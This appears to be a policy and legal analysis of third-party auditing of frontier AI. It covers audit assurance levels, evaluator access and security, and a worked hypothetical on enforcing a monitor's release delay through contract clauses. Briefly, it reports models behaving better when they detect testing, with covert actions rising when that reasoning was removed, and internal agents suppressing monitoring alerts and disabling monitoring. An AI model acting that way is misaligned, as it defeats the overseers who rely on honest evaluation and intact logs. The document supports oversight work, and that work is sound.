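An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper treats this as the best of current practice and a reasonable starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organization. The paper calls for the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

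AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons. Auditors at the higher levels take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine all relevant systems and practices. At AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously and can rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions.

In its 2025 review, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it acknowledged that a determined company could have gamed the process. Of the current pilots, Transluce's is probably closest to AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic looks nearer to AAL-2, though its limited view of the models' architecture counts against that.

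Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and they would get more work and influence if developers adopted its plan. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels are still useful, mainly because they discourage evaluators from overstating their work. The paper also calls for an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, because a favorable report on one version of a model shouldn't help to sell the next.

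### Deep access and the security objection

Evaluators have a good technical reason to want to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and some behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted parts of the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model where it considered whether it was being tested. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Evaluators could not have run that experiment with question-and-answer access alone.

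Developers reply that every outsider with deep access is another way for secrets to leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the work has ended. Developers also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival.

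Evaluators face these risks too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential that lets software use a model. The key only worked for models that were already public, but the theft could have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model.

Hurel and colleagues answer the objection by matching the protection to the type of access. They rate the danger of six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internal workings, and assign security measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. Evaluators would get only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. Google supported the project, so it is somewhat reassuring that the paper treats access and security as compatible.

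Apollo Research suggests running the most sensitive tests in isolated environments. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and lets only a few staff see the most restricted material, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

The objection is also weaker for evaluators who work on site. Developers already trust many of their own employees with the same material, and in California those employees can usually leave for a competitor. Six screened outsiders using company computers add fairly little to the risk of a leak. Copying a model's weights to an evaluator's own servers would increase that risk much more, and a developer is right to refuse to do it.

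Some security measures would damage the monitor's independence. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An engineer is unlikely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague from management is listening. The ban on working at two developers at once is fair for individuals, but if it applied to a whole organization, that organization would depend on a single developer for all its embedded work, which would make it much harder to publish a critical report.

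### Checking the monitor

An evaluator that can delay a release or damage a company's reputation needs somebody to check it. In financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from the work. California's registry will take on a small part of this role for AI auditors from 2029. Until then, the trustees of a common fund could oversee them under contract.

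The trustees could start with the repeat measurements used in Gujarat's pollution audits. Each year, a second evaluator would rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, with the same access, and publish any differences. This would catch careless work quite well, but two evaluators with similar backgrounds might share mistaken assumptions. The trustees should therefore include some reviewers from outside AI safety, such as an aviation investigator or an experienced financial auditor.

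The trustees should also hear complaints from the developer, its employees and members of the public who believe an evaluator got something wrong. If the evaluator was wrong, it should publish a correction as prominently as the original finding. The person who decides the complaint can't have worked on the assessment, for the same reason the court in *Cobell* would not let an investigator become a judge in the same dispute.

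## A worked test of a monitor with power to delay a release

Whether a developer obeys its monitor depends partly on what it would earn by refusing. In this numerical example, an invented developer, Alder, ignores its monitor's order to delay a release by 30 days. Every figure, date and probability about Alder is an assumption, but the laws and cases are real.

### The assumed facts

Alder is a Delaware corporation with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day. It expects a new model to add 10%, or $10 million a day. Alder will run the model on its own computers and sell access to it, so it could still withdraw the model after release.

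The monitor is a nonprofit that may postpone a release by 30 days if a model fails an agreed safety test. Alder plans to release its model on Friday, Day 5. On Monday, Day 1, the monitor reports a failed test and orders the delay, which moves the earliest release date to Day 35. Alder disputes the result and replies on Day 2 that it will release the model on Friday anyway.

### What refusing is worth

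Waiting costs Alder about 30 × $10 million = $300 million in revenue. The table shows how much of that it keeps if it releases on Day 5 and then faces the consequence in the first column.

| Consequence (all figures assumed) | Alder pays | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No damages clause, or one that a court strikes down; the monitor proves its own loss | $200,000 | Gain of $299.8 million |
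| A $50 million damages clause that a court enforces | $50 million | Gain of $250 million |
| A $300 million damages clause that a court enforces | $300 million | No gain |
| A contempt fine of $20 million a day for 30 days | $600 million | Loss of $300 million |
| A statutory fine of 3% of annual turnover | $1.095 billion | Loss of $795 million |

These figures are revenues, so they overstate what Alder would gain by breaking the clause. If running the model cost Alder half of what it earned, the gain from breaking a $50 million clause would fall from $250 million to $100 million, and Alder would still have a good financial reason to break it.

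A $300 million clause would remove the gain, but a court might well strike it down as a penalty because the monitor's own loss is close to nothing. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2023), which arose from Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a contract term that let a company claim the premium its stockholders would lose if a buyer abandoned a merger. The court treated that sum as a penalty because the premium would have gone to the stockholders, not the company, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Holds Target Cannot Recover Lost-Premium Damages* (2023). Alder's monitor would similarly be claiming money it had never stood to receive.

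The precedent has limits. *'Busted Deals' and Damages* (Micheletti and Rosenello, 2023) points out that the ruling arose from a request for a $3 million fee. *Lost-Premium Damages in M&A* (Chan and Petrin) argues that the court was wrong. Delaware made lost-premium terms enforceable in merger agreements from August 2024, but a monitor's contract isn't a merger agreement.

Suppose Alder's lawyers estimate a 40% chance that a court would enforce the $300 million clause. The expected cost of refusing is about $120 million, which leaves Alder about $180 million ahead on average. Raising the sum to $750 million would eliminate that advantage at the same odds, but a court would be less likely to enforce the larger sum because it looks more like a penalty.

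The monitor also could not collect the payment unless it had ordered a delay. This conflicts with the condition, in the researchers' open letter reported by AFP, that rewards must not depend on findings.

The contract could better deter an early release by requiring Alder to withdraw the model for 30 days once a court rules against it, however late the ruling comes. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld a similar remedy in *Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012). Martin Marietta had breached two agreements by using confidential information from its rival Vulcan in a hostile takeover bid. The trial court blocked the bid for four months, roughly the time between its launch and the expiry of one agreement, even though that agreement had expired by the time the court ruled.

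A late withdrawal would cost Alder about as much as waiting would have. The penalty rule shouldn't apply, because Alder would be keeping a promise rather than paying a sum. A judge might still hesitate to order a withdrawal that cut off customers who relied on the model.

### The calendar

| Version | Day 1 | Days 2 to 4 | Day 5, if no judge has ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Monitor notifies Alder | Monitor asks the Court of Chancery for a temporary restraining order | Alder can release |
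| Charter | Monitor notifies Alder's board | Monitor sues in the Court of Chancery as a stockholder | Alder can release, but its directors would knowingly break the charter |
| Court order | Monitor reports the failed test to the judge | Alder asks the judge to lift the delay | Alder must wait |
| Settlement | Monitor alerts the attorney general | Attorney general decides whether to act, then sues in state court | Alder can release, unless a judge has entered the settlement as an order |
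| Statute | Monitor objects and an official confirms the delay | Alder asks a federal court to block the official | Alder must wait |

A slow court favors the side that doesn't need a ruling, and a recent case gives a rough idea of how long rulings take. In July 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images, and asked for emergency relief on July 29. The judge refused a temporary restraining order two days later and a preliminary injunction on September 4, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On that timetable, a monitor that went to court on Day 2 would get a ruling on a temporary order on Day 4. The ruling on an injunction would come on Day 39, four days after the delay had ended, so the monitor would have to win the temporary order.

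xAI lost partly because it had waited about three months after the law passed, a delay that Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) put in its headline. Alder's monitor should file on Day 2 and negotiate afterwards.

### Under a contract

The monitor sues in Delaware's Court of Chancery, assuming the contract chose that court. To get a temporary restraining order, it must show a claim with some plausible basis, a threat of imminent irreparable harm, and a balance of hardships in its favor. The claim is easy to show if the contract states the 30 days plainly. One sentence in the contract can also establish irreparable harm. In *Martin Marietta*, the companies had agreed that money would not be a sufficient remedy for a breach, and the court held that such a stipulation is enough on its own.

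The balance of hardships is more difficult for the monitor. Alder can point to $10 million a day in lost revenue, while the monitor has almost no financial loss. The monitor would answer that Alder accepted this cost when it signed. *Martin Marietta* also supports the monitor, because the court gave little weight to a delay that the company had brought on itself.

Alder would ask the court to make the monitor post security for the full $300 million, which is more than four times the commitments METR had raised by August. Alder would also argue that section 141(a) invalidates the veto, though that argument is weaker against a single 30-day pause.

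If its terms are well drafted, the monitor has a reasonable chance of stopping the release by Friday, but it would have almost no chance under the terms that evaluators have published so far.

### Under a charter provision

Here the monitor holds a special share and sues as a stockholder. It must show that the charter forbids the release and that the monitor followed the charter's procedure. Section 141(a) is no longer an obstacle, so Alder is left with factual arguments, such as that the model falls outside the provision or that the monitor ran the test incorrectly.

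Most of the pressure on the directors comes before anyone goes to court. On Day 2, Alder's lawyers would have to warn them that by approving the release they would knowingly break the charter, which is a breach of loyalty. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones. Directors who would let the company pay $50 million may be much less willing to risk their own money. Alder would probably stop the release by Friday, perhaps without a lawsuit.

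### Under a court order

In this example, a federal judge has already found that Alder broke the law. The judgment bars Alder from releasing a model for 30 days after the monitor reports a failed test, unless the judge shortens the wait. Alder therefore has to persuade the judge by Friday, and the delay continues if the judge does not rule.

If Alder released the model anyway, the plaintiff in the original case would ask the judge to hold Alder in contempt. The plaintiff would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that Alder had disobeyed a clear order. The judge could then fine Alder $20 million a day, twice what the model earns, until Alder withdrew it. The penalty rule for contracts wouldn't limit that fine.

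Alder's best argument is that the monitor has taken over the judge's job, but that argument is weak if the judgment specifies the test and the passing score. This version helps the monitor only if a judgment already exists, since nobody could win a case against Alder in four days.

### Under a settlement with an attorney general

In this scenario, Alder has signed an undertaking with a state attorney general to honor the monitor's delays, but no judge has entered it as an order. The monitor can't enforce the undertaking, so it calls the attorney general's office on Day 1. The office's lawyers have until Day 4 to study the test results, decide whether to act and, if so, file in state court. They must show a likely breach and explain why the public would suffer if the judge waited.

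Four days is very little time. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier filed Florida's motion against OpenAI in the Highlands County circuit court. The motion was still pending after about seven weeks, though he was asking for much more than a 30-day pause and OpenAI had not agreed to any of it. He argued that OpenAI and Altman had "asked the government to tie them to the mast." An attorney general with Alder's signature could make that argument much more strongly.

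Alder would say that the attorney general had simply adopted a private group's opinion. It might also complain that the state was singling it out, as OpenAI did when California sued. The attorney general's office could answer the first complaint if it had its own expert ready on Day 1, and it could largely answer the second by pointing to Alder's signature.

The settlement's wording also matters. California is seeking an order that OpenAI test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A general duty like that would give lawyers little to enforce in four days. If the settlement named the test and the 30-day wait, and a judge entered it as an order, Alder would need the judge's permission to release on Friday.

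### Under a statute

Suppose a statute lets a licensed monitor object to a release and gives an official one day to confirm or reject the objection. If the official confirms it, the law bars the release for 30 days. No American statute does this yet, but *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 have stressed the need to regulate AI.

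Alder would have to sue the official and win an injunction of its own. It would argue that the statute gives government power to a private body and that the official approved the objection without examining it.

Two rulings from 2026 suggest how a judge might respond. In xAI's case, the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon in March, the same month it sued. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's measures, including labeling the company a supply chain risk, appeared arbitrary and designed to punish it, according to the Associated Press' *Federal judge temporarily blocks the Pentagon from branding AI firm Anthropic* (2026).

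The delay would probably stand if the official followed the statute, but he could lose quickly in court if he used it against a company he disliked. Even in such a case, Lin postponed the effect of her order by a week, and a similar postponement would cost Alder another $70 million.

If Alder ignored the official, a fine at the EU AI Act's maximum rate of 3% would be $36.5 billion × 0.03 = $1.095 billion, treating all of Alder's assumed revenue as turnover. Refusing would lose Alder money on average if it put the chance of paying that fine above about 27%, because 27.4% of $1.095 billion is $300 million, the amount it would gain by refusing. The most Illinois can fine a developer for a first violation is $1 million, which equals 2.4 hours of the new model's revenue.

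The 3% fine applies to breaches of the law, such as refusing a measure that the European Commission has requested. If the private monitor's only authority came from a contract, Alder could not be fined for ignoring its delay unless Alder also broke a legal duty.

### Model clauses and the faults that defeat them

The wording below is for a contract, though a charter or judgment could use much of it. Its thresholds and deadlines are assumed. Schedule 1 would list each test and its passing score.

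**Scope**

> This agreement covers every model that Alder trains using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and every later version of such a model. "Release" means giving anyone outside Alder access to the model, including for a trial. Alder may not change Schedule 1 without the monitor's written consent.

Faults that would defeat it:

- The contract covers "frontier models" without defining them.
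- "Release" means only a public launch, so Alder can sell the model to selected customers first.
- Alder can lower a passing score after seeing the results.

This clause doesn't cover a model that Alder uses only internally. If the parties want it to, they should add internal use to the definition of release.

**Access**

> Within one business day of a request, Alder shall give the monitor access to the model, the test records, the original monitoring logs and any employee who worked on the tests. Alder may withhold only customer data and legally privileged material, and shall list what it withholds. The monitor may treat a test as failed if Alder withholds anything else needed to run or check it.

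Faults that would defeat it:

- The contract promises only "agreed access", a phrase that Mother Jones criticized in OpenAI's description of METR's terms.
- Alder can refuse on broad grounds such as security or intellectual property, which could cover almost anything the monitor needs.
- Alder chooses which employees the monitor can interview.
- The monitor sees only summaries of the logs. OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press, so a monitor also needs to know when the logging stopped.

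**Delay**

> If a covered model fails a Schedule 1 test, the monitor may, by written notice, postpone the model's release once, for 30 days from the planned date. If Alder releases the model early, Alder shall withdraw it for 30 days if the monitor so demands. Money would not be a sufficient remedy for a breach, and a court may order performance without requiring security. The nonprofit named in Schedule 2 may also enforce this clause, and its right to do so vests on signature.

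Faults that would defeat it:

- The monitor may only "recommend" a delay.
- The monitor may act whenever it considers a model "unsafe", which invites a dispute about the meaning of the word.
- The monitor can renew the delay indefinitely, which makes the section 141(a) problem worse.
- Alder may pay a fee instead of waiting.
- A standard clause elsewhere in the contract denies rights to outsiders. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Luigi Crispo v. Elon R. Musk* notes that Delaware courts give such clauses real weight, particularly if they list exceptions and leave the claimant out. The contract should therefore list the second nonprofit as an exception. Once its right has vested, Alder and the monitor can't remove it without the nonprofit's consent.

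**Appeal**

> Alder may challenge a delay before the arbitrator named in Schedule 3 within two business days of the notice. The arbitrator shall decide within five business days whether the model failed a Schedule 1 test. The delay remains in force until the arbitrator ends it. Either side may ask the Court of Chancery for an emergency order at any time.

Faults that would defeat it:

- An appeal suspends the delay, so Alder can release the model simply by filing one.
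- The parties have to choose an arbitrator after the dispute starts, which could take weeks.
- All disputes go to arbitration, with no exception for an emergency request to a court.

A quick appeal also protects Alder. If the monitor was wrong, the arbitrator would end the delay by Day 10, and Alder would lose about $50 million instead of $300 million. This limit on Alder's losses may be the monitor's best argument when it negotiates the veto.

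**Publication**

> On the day it gives notice, the monitor may publish the fact of the delay, the name of the failed test and its conclusion. Before it publishes anything more, Alder has two business days to request redactions of customer data, trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse the model. Alder may not redact a conclusion, and the monitor may publicly dispute any redaction. This clause overrides every confidentiality term in this agreement.

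The redaction terms resemble those that NDTV reported for METR at Anthropic.

Faults that would defeat it:

- Alder must approve the text, or has no deadline for requesting redactions and can wait until after Friday.
- Alder may redact "confidential information", which could include the failed test itself.
- The right to publish ends when Alder terminates the contract.
- The confidentiality clause conflicts with the right to publish. In *Martin Marietta*, the company claimed that an exception for legally required disclosures let it publish its rival's information. The court read the agreement as allowing that only after an outside legal demand and advance notice to the rival. A monitor that relied on a similarly vague exception could find itself facing an injunction before Alder did.
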